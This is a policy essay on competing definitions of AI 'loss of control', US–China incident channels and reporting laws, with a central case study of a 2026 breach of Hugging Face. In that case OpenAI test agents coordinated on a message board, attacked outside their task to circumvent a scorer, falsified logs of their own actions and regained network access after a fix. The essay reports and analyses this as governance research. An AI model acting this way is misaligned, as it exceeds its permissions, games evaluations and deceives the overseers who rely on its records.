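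Unofficial texts can also be vague. In October 2025, American and Chinese delegations to a dialogue on the digital economy produced a consensus text, which the National Committee on US–China Relations published (NCUSCR, 2025). On AI, the delegations recognised "systemic risks that no single country can address alone", a phrase about as vague as anything the presidents have said. They were also discussing tariffs and market access, and had less reason to specify which risks they meant.

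A more convincing explanation is that the choice of definition affects who is responsible. If the two governments defined loss of control as AI that escapes everyone's control, most of the duties would fall on American laboratories, at least for now, because they build the most capable models. If they included capabilities that spread through downloaded models, more of the duties would fall on China, where many leading companies publish their weights. Bessent has already spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. The signatories of the Shanghai statement did not have to give up anything under either definition.

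The American side also faces a domestic obstacle. Trump has dismissed warnings of catastrophic AI risk as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, so he would find it awkward to sign a definition that describes such a risk. Chinese officials have less of a problem because their own framework warns of AI that breaks away from human control, which partly reverses the two sides' positions in 2024.

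The governments may not have tried to define "loss of control" yet, so none of this proves that they refused to. Brookings, an American think tank, recommends that technical experts from both countries exchange information regularly and discuss red lines only once they trust each other more. Under that plan, a definition would come late. Concordia AI reports that a Tsinghua scholar wants the dialogue to take on narrow tasks, including talks on terminology and risk frameworks, joint exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents.

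An incident may happen before the exercises are held and the terminology is agreed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" if no agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds.

### What an incident channel would have to settle

Imagine that the channel opens tomorrow, with one official on duty in Washington and another in Beijing. An American company makes Osprey. The officials would have to decide which of these events justify a call:

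| Event | Reason to call | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Osprey escapes during a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port | China might mistake it for an American attack | How much access or damage is enough, and whether China would believe the explanation |
| Someone steals Osprey's weights | The thief might use them against either country | Washington may suspect that the thief is Chinese |
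| Terrorists use Osprey to plan an attack with a pathogen | Both countries are in danger | Whether misuse by people counts as an AI incident at all |
| A finance ministry can no longer write a budget without Osprey | None | Nothing has happened on any particular day |

The first row is essential to the channel. Another commentary from Tsinghua CISS warns that, given current mistrust, one side could easily misread a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation. The Tsinghua scholar whom Concordia AI cites has the same worry about malfunctions. For example, Chinese port officials who find an intruder on their network, working from American servers, cannot tell whether a person sent it. A call from Washington could help, but only if Chinese officials believe it. They might doubt it, because a government that had ordered the attack would have the same reason to call and blame a machine.

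The two sides would need to agree on what evidence comes with a call, such as logs that show what Osprey was told to do. But logs can also reveal how a company trains and tests its models. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

The officials would also need a threshold for making a call, and American experts already suggest different ones. Triolo expects a likely trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would lead to fewer calls, but they would come after the harm had occurred. Triolo's seems better suited to preventing a misunderstanding, which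 would begin when someone notices the intrusion. However, agents may gain unauthorised access so often that officials stop paying attention to the calls.

The terrorist case raises a question that Bessent's two examples left open, namely which incidents a channel should cover. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks with AI. A channel for both would need different people on each side for each type of incident. If Osprey has escaped, the caller should be an engineer who knows how to stop it. If terrorists have used it, Osprey may be working normally, and the other government needs to know who they are and where they are going. Police and intelligence services can already share that information, so the governments could leave such cases to them and lose little. If the governments do include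 attacks, they should say so explicitly. Otherwise, a Chinese official who reads "incident" as any kind of *shīkòng* might expect a warning that an American never thought of sending.

An American official is unlikely to report the theft of a model's weights to a country where the stolen copy may be running. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing them. Published models cause a different problem. If a copy of a Chinese open model attacked an American bank from a server in Brazil, the Chinese government could truthfully say that it did not know who was running the copy and could not switch it off.

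Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. That precedent favours starting with the port and leaving the rest for later. Incidents involving ships and aircraft are easier to deal with, however, because navies usually know within minutes that something has gone wrong, while a government may not know that an AI company has lost control of a system. Triolo points out that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. California's law allows up to 15 days for a report, and some companies may not have to report at all, so the American official on duty might first hear about the escape from Chinese officials.

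## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 under four definitions

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into its network. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that nobody knew at that point which model was behind the attack. Later that month, OpenAI learned with Hugging Face's help that its own AI agents had carried it out.

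### What the agents did

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR's outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote it after six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information, and they agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or response.

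OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In OpenAI's trials, no model had solved 198 of them, some of which are probably impossible. From 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on an improvised board, mostly about the unsolved tasks, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

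OpenAI describes the motive as cheating, since the agents were looking for solutions online. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying less to steal answers than to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to reject any reached by the wrong route. They attacked Hugging Face to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

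Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

### Four definitions, four tests

**The European code** counts it as loss of control when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Nothing suggests that OpenAI could no longer modify its models. Nobody at OpenAI tried to stop the attack while it was under way, and the agents stopped when the company shut them down. Whether the breach counts as loss of control therefore depends on whether OpenAI could still reliably direct the agents.

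The disobedience looks like a pattern rather than the act of a single agent. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% of them joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. OpenAI also found that one of the main model's training runs had made it more likely to probe systems it had no legitimate reason to access.

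OpenAI could answer that it still had the ability to direct the model but neglected to use it. After the breach, it ran a similar test with the instructions and software from its commercial products and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These are the company's own early figures, and a hundredfold drop from 700 agents would still leave seven. The breach probably meets the code's definition, but calling it a loss of control would have changed little in practice, because the code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach applies whatever the cause.

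**The 2026 International AI Safety Report** defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control being extremely costly or impossible. The breach may meet the first condition, because for three days nobody who could have switched the agents off knew what they were doing. Whether it does depends on whether control means being able to act or being in a position to know that one should.

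The breach was almost certainly not a loss of control under this definition, because it does not meet the second half. Hugging Face expelled the agents without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI stopped the tests soon after it investigated. The clean-up was harder than the shutdown. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access to a part of OpenAI's network that earlier agents had compromised, and the company had to rebuild some of its systems. That was expensive, but much less so than switching off the data centres that hospitals and banks rely on would be.

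**California's SB 53** makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach injured nobody, so officials never had to decide whether OpenAI had lost control. The law's categories for stolen weights and catastrophic harm do not apply for similar reasons. The remaining category is deception of the developer, which is reportable only if the model uses it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

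*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined these conditions in July and found all of them uncertain, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR later reported that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless they refer to different records.

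In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. It is debatable whether a scorer counts as part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", because it grades work rather than guarding against misconduct. But the records the agents falsified are also the ones a company would consult to find out what its agents had been doing.

The act's exception for tests covers those designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking, as Arnold and Llerena point out. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that seems too broad.

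They consider catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the breach did limited damage and was far from causing mass deaths. However, OpenAI's report calls the breach the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and describes a critical shift in the security landscape. This would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that the breach showed no material increase in risk.

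Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke sixteen days before METR published its findings on falsified records, and the question about deception is still open. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

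Under **the Hawley–Blumenthal bill**, the breach is a loss-of-control scenario. The bill has the easiest test to meet, since any one of seven alternatives is enough, and almost any malfunction would qualify. The agents deviated from the rules that isolated them, altered OpenAI's systems without authorisation, operated beyond the intended scope and pursued a goal nobody had given them. They may also have subverted oversight, depending on how one regards the falsified records. It is more debatable whether they disobeyed their instructions, because, as KQED puts it, OpenAI had told them to hack but not to "leave the building".

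| Text | Test | Facts that bear on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Hundreds of agents joined an attack outside their task, but stopped when OpenAI shut them down | Probably yes |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Hugging Face expelled the agents; OpenAI could stop them once it knew | No |
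| SB 53, loss of control | It causes death or bodily injury | The breach injured nobody | Not reportable, whether or not OpenAI lost control |
| SB 53, deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test for deception, and shows greater catastrophic risk | Some agents falsified records, apparently to fool a scorer | Officials say no; uncertain |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of seven kinds of unwanted behaviour | At least four apply | Yes |

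An American official telling a Chinese colleague whether the Hugging Face breach was a loss of control could cite American texts to support either answer.

### Which of the four meanings fits

The breach comes closest to AI acting against its developers. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that they recognised the attack as unethical and joined anyway, partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers". Early reports had made the agents sound more innocent. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have regarded their work as cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well be right that the agents did not want to cause damage.

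It is less clear that the agents resisted correction, because nobody tried to correct them during the attack. The closest thing to a correction came a few days earlier. On 5 July OpenAI took offline an internal service that agents had compromised, and it resumed testing on 7 July with new restrictions. By 8 July agents had found another way to exchange messages. This got around OpenAI's fix, but there is no evidence that the agents understood the fix as an attempt to correct them.

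The period before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible is relevant to loss of control in the sense of developers losing track of their models. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison calls this his favourite detail.

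According to OpenAI, the models kept running on its own machines, and only their commands reached the outside world. OpenAI knew where the models were and who was running them, but not what they were doing. This differs from the usual case, in which a developer loses track of a model. Someone reading the message board might have prevented the attack, but even a perfect register of every copy would not have prevented it.

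A register would have helped with the clean-up. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything that used the main model's family. On 29 July, OpenAI found another version from the same family and shut that down too. OpenAI had overlooked a version of its most worrying model for six days inside its own buildings, which is a reason to be cautious about developers' promises to track copies elsewhere.

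OpenAI had also received warnings. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the problems of early July, the managers responsible for incidents did not realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Ignorance of the behaviour is therefore only part of the explanation, since some employees had seen it and had not recognised it as dangerous.

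States did not lose control of weapons knowledge in the breach, but OpenAI predicts that criminals and hostile governments will build similar groups of agents and use them deliberately. That would count as dangerous capabilities spreading, though others would have to acquire them first.

Humanity's loss of influence is the definition least connected to the event, though the investigation offers a small example of dependence on AI. With only six days to review about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

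### What people called it

Before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). OpenAI's (2026) announcement on 21 July had "security incident" in its title, and Common Dreams quotes the company calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". By late August, the emphasis had shifted towards alignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes actions that were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

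The new description hardly changed the remedies OpenAI proposed. In July, when it was still calling the breach a security incident, it wanted better alignment, better protection during tests and better monitoring. Its August plan kept all three and added incident response.

The milder descriptions from outsiders came from people who looked at how OpenAI had set up the test. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, cybersecurity expert Junade Ali said an agent had been "given indirect access to the internet" and had tried to cheat. His description makes the breach sound like a result of poor security in the test. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had done the same things. He replied that people would probably call it cyber-espionage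 and expect an indictment or sanctions.

Others described the breach in terms of control. Fortune (2026) published the view that the hack should be "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". A month later, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke away from human control", which is nearly the same phrase the Chinese framework uses for its most extreme AI risk.

Politicians who used the same label for the breach wanted different responses. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley wrote of "AI models going rogue" and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless". He opened an investigation and sought the details OpenAI had redacted. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois also spoke of models "going rogue", but they asked the companies for an industry-wide safety pact. Nathan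 Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who spoke of "loss-of-control incidents" to Mission Local, regretted that California had not required audits.

Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest. He accused the companies of building systems they could not reliably control and threatened Senate action unless they paused advanced development, TechSpot reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to Sanders's position. He said that the cyberattack had forced his company to pause model training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). People's demands seem to have depended more on their powers and interests than on their vocabulary. A Senate chairman can demand documents, while state legislators have no authority over companies nationwide, so they have to ask for a pact.

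On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the breach as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. They would also have to report a loss-of-control scenario, but only if it occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the bill might not require a report of the breach it cites. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before the attack became public, which probably explains the gap.

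A kill switch would not have stopped the attack either, because OpenAI could have shut the agents down on any day of the attack but did not know that it should.

### The October 2026 review of the evidence

The review by Uuk and colleagues assesses only active, unintended loss of control. It concentrates on systems that seek power, meaning that they gather resources, protect themselves and resist interference because doing so helps with almost any goal. It leaves out systems that are merely unpredictable.

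They looked for evidence of eight properties that such a system would need. Three of them rated each study separately on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment, and the majority rating counted. The overall judgement was no higher than "weakly plausible", partly because no study scored well on the last criterion. The selection may also favour alarming findings, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

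The models in the review are too old for it to take account of the breach, but six of the properties can be compared with what happened:

| Property | Grade in the review | What the breach adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) | Weakly plausible | A strong example, with real damage to an outsider |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Falsified records, but aimed at a scorer |
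| Agency | Weakly plausible | One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Some agents risked their own tasks to help the group |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Agents expected a scorer to judge them, but were wrong about how |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Little, since the attack did not depend on it |

The row on self-preservation is the most surprising, because a power-seeking system is expected to protect itself. METR found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, and "recruiters" that pressured others to do the same. A group of agents might still seek power while treating individual members as expendable, as an army does, but most of the theory is about a single system. The agents' goal of passing a test was also modest.

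Uuk and colleagues warn that for the most dangerous properties, good evidence about real conditions may be impossible to collect responsibly. No ethics committee would approve an experiment in which 700 agents attack a company without its consent. The breach accidentally provided some of this evidence, but its conditions differed from those of an ordinary customer's agent because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and some of the tasks were impossible. Anyone assessing the evidence must also rely on records that OpenAI selected, that some of the agents had falsified, and that another copy of one of the models had helped to read.

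## Whether to define the term

Officials could avoid many arguments about events like the Hugging Face breach if they agreed on a definition of loss of control. Some researchers want a precise definition because they fear false alarms and missed warnings. But a definition that is clear enough for a company to know what to report may also give a government a reason not to sign the text. Many lawyers and diplomats have found that people who disagree can still sign a text together if it leaves out what they disagree about.

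### Grading by damage

Apollo Research's scale, which runs from deviation to bounded loss of control to strict loss of control, is the most systematic attempt to define the term precisely. Stix and colleagues wanted to prevent people from using the term every time a chatbot disobeys, since the public may then come to think of the whole risk as remote and speculative. They were also concerned that officials may overlook the early signs of a real case if nobody knows what the term means.

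The researchers began with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and looked for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. Most of the works never used the phrase "loss of control", so the researchers kept a scenario if it fitted the definition in the European code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 International AI Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus. That left 40 scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, and the researchers had to make rough calculations of their own for half of those. The 12 include engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure, a large war and four cases of human extinction.

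Each scenario then got a place on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set off. Scores run from 0, for damage of $1, to 100, for damage of $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(damage in dollars) ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

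Each extra point multiplies the damage by about 1.4. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion in damage, which is a score of 62. The least damaging scenario on the graph is at $30 billion, a score of about 71.

The line comes from a 2011 American assessment of national risks, which set a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation. If Osprey did $500 million of damage to a power grid, this would be a national event by the lower threshold but only a deviation on the scale.

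Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer from this that "loss of control" does not refer to smaller events. The inference is weak because people who write about the future dangers of AI choose large disasters, and few would publish a scenario about a small deviation, such as a summary that runs 20 words too long. Most of the works also do not contain the phrase, so they are poor evidence of how people use it.

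Stix and colleagues found it too difficult to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same economic figure for both axes of their graph, which puts all 12 scenarios on a diagonal line. They think the two measures are close enough for these scenarios, and they invite others to improve the method. But the measures can differ. Osprey might destroy a bank's records in a minute, and an engineer might then switch it off. Or it might add a small fee to everyone's electricity bill for ten years because nobody can find all its copies. The total damage could be the same, but the electricity fee seems a much clearer case of lost control.

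The scale does help prevent false alarms. OpenAI's Operator agent once bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues grade this as a deviation, along with the deleted database. They doubt that the European drafters meant to include such cases, although the code's definition, read literally, covers them.

However, the Hugging Face breach did limited damage, so it would presumably be a deviation too. An official who relied on the grade would give an attack on a company by 700 agents no more attention than an unwanted purchase. Stix and colleagues recognise this difficulty and write that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events. To identify those, officials would have to look at what the system was doing as well as how much damage it did.

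They also can't learn from a scenario's severity who lost control of what. Suppose two pandemics each cause $5 trillion of damage. One begins when Osprey, acting against its developers, orders a pathogen from a careless laboratory. The other begins when the terrorists with the fake vaccine laboratory use Osprey's answers to make the pathogen themselves. Both score 86 and count as bounded loss of control. The government urgently needs engineers who can stop Osprey in the first case, but it needs the police in the second, where switching Osprey off would achieve very little. The graph can't separate the two because Stix and colleagues classified scenarios by outcome, after finding the chains of causes too tangled to sort consistently.

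*Signals in the Noise* distinguishes an agent that escapes and gathers resources from one that an institution deploys legitimately but that exceeds its intended role. Investigators might detect an escaped agent from its network traffic, but they would do better to look for the other kind in procurement records and budgets. The distinction is separate from severity, so two officials who gave an incident the same severity score could still look for it in different places.

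The scale leaves out human disempowerment, so the finance ministry that can no longer write a budget gets no score. The ministry's loss would be hard to quantify anyway, since the budgets are good and the damage might be zero every year until Osprey failed.

### Control as the ability to achieve goals

Stix and colleagues never define control itself, which Chin and colleagues set out to do. By their definition, people are in control if they can choose "plausibly attainable" goals that would not come about by themselves, and can reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, or a fair lottery, because nobody can win it reliably. Having power over things is not enough either, since a farmer with an excellent harvest will still go hungry if he cannot cook.

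On this account, people need four things to be in control. They must be able to choose their goals and change them. They need a working loop in which they notice what is happening, decide what to do and act. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a term from the study of control systems. And if several people or systems are involved, their goals must be sufficiently aligned. AI could damage any of these without gaining power over anyone. For example, if people use AI to swamp the courts with fake evidence, judges may no longer be able to decide cases properly.

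The definition fits all four meanings of loss of control once someone specifies who has which goal. A developer wants Osprey to run only under supervision, or wants only approved customers to run it. A government wants to keep terrorists from making a weapon. The budget example fits less obviously, because the ministers want a good budget and get one every year. But they sign whatever Osprey produces and no longer choose what to spend the country's money on, so they have lost the ability to set goals, which is half of the definition.

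This breadth makes the definition unsuitable for a law. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. Their examples of how AI can undermine control include an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy. A reporting duty that used this definition would therefore produce even more paperwork than the Hawley–Blumenthal one. The definition also applies to anyone's goals. If Osprey refuses to help a terrorist who could otherwise have made a pathogen, the terrorist has lost control in the same sense as a judge who cannot tell real evidence from fake.

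A definition works better as a set of questions for negotiators to ask before they sign an agreement. If two governments want to promise that AI will remain under human control, each can write down whose goals it has in mind and what those people must be able to do. If one writes that engineers must be able to stop a program, and the other that regulators must be able to keep a subject out of the news, the negotiators will at least know what they disagree about.

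### A narrow definition for drastic measures

Gruetzemacher instead adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. He chooses it because it covers only catastrophes, and he acknowledges that other frameworks for responding to loss of control use broader definitions.

His remedies, which he sorts into three classes, explain the choice. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures include shutting down cloud regions and parts of the network. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. A coding agent deleting a database would not justify giving an official that power.

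How broad a definition should be depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. If a rule only requires a developer to write down what happened, a false alarm wastes a few hours, so the rule can cover many events. A rule that allows someone to cut off a country's electricity should cover very few. This is a good reason to doubt that a single definition of loss of control could serve for research, company reports and national emergencies.

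A narrow definition is harder to use during an incident than afterwards, because an official would have to know that regaining control would be extremely costly before anyone had tried. Gruetzemacher says that Class 2 measures require extremely confident verification, but he leaves both detection and verification outside his framework. He suggests that catastrophic events may often be easier to detect than lesser ones. That is plausible for a system that has already brought down a network, but less plausible for one that hides until it is ready to act.

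The definition is also less strict in practice than it looks. Class 0 includes events that developers could trivially stop without outside help, and it is hard to see how regaining control in those cases could be extremely costly. Gruetzemacher also leaves out geopolitics, so he does not have to consider whether rival governments would accept his definition. Such a government might reasonably ask who would decide that an incident justified shutting down networks on its territory.

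### Agreement without shared reasons

The case for open wording draws heavily on an observation about judges in Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). Sunstein argues that people who disagree deeply about justice can run a legal system together by making incompletely theorised agreements. They agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, but not on the fundamental principle behind it. For example, people can support the same law protecting an endangered species because they believe they have duties to nature, because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, or because it might one day provide a medicine.

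One of Sunstein's examples is the United States Sentencing Commission. Its seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes, but they could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, and they had no evidence on how small differences in punishment affected crime. They gave up on finding a general theory and started from the average sentences judges had given. This avoided the argument, though as Sunstein points out, the old sentences might have reflected ignorance or prejudice.

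Such agreements make defeat easier to accept. The losers in a case "lose a decision, but not the world", because the court has not rejected their deepest beliefs. The agreements also leave room for people to change their minds, which seems useful when AI is changing so quickly.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on a general principle whose application is still in dispute. For example, people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. He argues that countries need agreements on abstract principles to write a constitution, and agreements on particular practices to live under one.

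The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration agreed on an abstract phrase, "issues of control". Biden and Xi's understanding on nuclear weapons is closer to an agreement on a result, which is that a human makes the decision to use them. Both presidents can insist on that even if one fears a software error and the other fears losing authority over his generals.

Sunstein's argument therefore supports vague summit declarations less than it might seem to. He is most interested in agreements that settle the result but leave the reasons open. He notes that legislators often tell an agency to make something "reasonable" and let it work out the details. But the agency then writes rules, and courts can review them. Most international declarations on AI have no equivalent process, so the details may remain unsettled.

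Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They were writing about researchers rather than governments. Some researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and others about much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas argued that both groups could, for different reasons, support the same policies, such as limits on military AI or more caution about research that criminals could misuse. They recommended this approach when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the problem is urgent.

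Their historical examples suggest that division can weaken a field's influence on policy. A public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s may have had this effect. By contrast, a group of American scientists opposed to missile defences stayed largely in agreement on concrete policies, built links with Soviet colleagues, and helped lead to the 1972 treaty that limited such defences.

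Charlotte Stix later led the Apollo study, which asks for a precise definition. This is compatible with her earlier position, because Stix and Maas had already warned in 2021 against agreements that settle on a phrase like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" instead of a certification scheme with specific safety tests. They called this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", in which people stop discussing their differences and get no useful policy in return.

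The Apollo study contains something like an incompletely theorised agreement. Researchers disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control, so Stix and colleagues recommend limits on where people deploy a system, what it can access and what it may do. For example, a company can refuse to give Osprey the payroll system's password without first deciding whether Osprey is deceptive.

Agreements of this kind have drawbacks even when they are concrete. Stix and Maas warn that they can be brittle, because nobody has worked out which future question will make them fail. A quick agreement may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy.

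Constructive ambiguity carries a greater risk than an incompletely theorised agreement on a result, in which the parties know what they will do and disagree about why. Parties that rely on constructive ambiguity may not have agreed on what they will do. Brookings' *When Ambiguity Is Destructive* traces the technique to Henry Kissinger's diplomacy in the 1970s and argues that it prolonged and eventually doomed the Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestinians. PONARS Eurasia's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* is more favourable, provided all sides knowingly accept the ambiguity. Its examples include German reunification and the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine.

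The Minsk agreements are now an unfortunate example, because Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But the failure of an ambiguous agreement does not show that a precise one would have done better. The parties might have refused to sign a more precise text, and the fighting might have continued without a pause.

### When to leave the wording open

Open wording works well for starting talks. Two governments can agree to meet without defining loss of control, and finding out what the other side means by it is a good reason to meet. If they insisted on a definition first, they might spend a year negotiating before the talks began.

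Leaving the term loosely defined also suits shared research. A fund for research on loss of control could pay one team to test off switches and another to study ministries that depend on AI. If one team's definition proves useless, the fund has wasted one grant. The countries at Bletchley supported a scientific report without defining its subject precisely, and the report was able to supply a definition and then revise it a year later. A definition in a treaty would have been much harder to revise.

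Reporting duties are different because the person who has to apply the text usually took no part in negotiating it. The FRONTIER Act would give an employee of Osprey's developer 72 hours to decide what the term means, a question the legislators had avoided, and her employer would prefer the narrow reading. If a rival company chose the broad one, officials could learn nothing from comparing the two companies' incident counts. Courts might eventually settle the meaning, but only after several incidents had gone unreported.

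Emergency notification between governments is harder still, since there are only hours to decide and probably no court. A vague agreement could be worse than none. Suppose Osprey gets into the computers of a Chinese port. The American official on duty does not call Beijing, because he understands "loss of control" to mean that nobody can switch Osprey off, and the developer has just switched it off. His Chinese counterpart expects a call whenever an AI system crosses the border. When no call comes, she concludes that the Americans are hiding an attack. Without the agreement, she would not have expected a call, so she would have inferred nothing from the silence.

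There is some evidence from other fields that governments take precise wording more seriously than vague wording. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, point out that this is hard to test because negotiators tend to use vague language for controversial subjects. A government that neglects a vague promise may simply have disliked it from the start. To avoid this problem, they studied an agreement whose wording governments had almost no chance to weaken.

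In a summary of their research, Linos and Pegram conclude that firm standards can change what governments do even when the standards are not binding. Weak wording on disputed points may be counterproductive, because governments may concentrate on the firm tasks at the expense of the vague ones. An AI agreement that firmly required reports of stolen model weights but vaguely encouraged human control might therefore lead governments to report thefts and neglect human control.

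Negotiators could instead keep the phrase out of the clauses that people must act on. Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that lawyers who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. A notification agreement could require a call whenever an AI system enters a computer in the other country without permission, or keeps running for an hour after its operator has ordered it to stop. Officials could apply both rules without agreeing on whether either event was a loss of control. The phrase could stay in the introduction, where no one would have to act on it.

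A list like this will have gaps. It does not cover a system that deceives its operator while staying on its own servers, and a company could restart its clock by giving a new order after 59 minutes. The parties could add a general clause for other serious incidents, though that would bring back some of the vagueness. They could also review the list every year. An imperfect list still seems much better than a phrase with four meanings when someone must apply the text within hours.

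### How to tell whether ambiguity made a signature possible

Showing that rivals signed a text only because it was vague requires evidence that at least one government would have refused a clearer text because of what it meant. A long list of signatures on a vague text is weak evidence of this, since the text may also require nothing of its signatories, as was the case at Bletchley.

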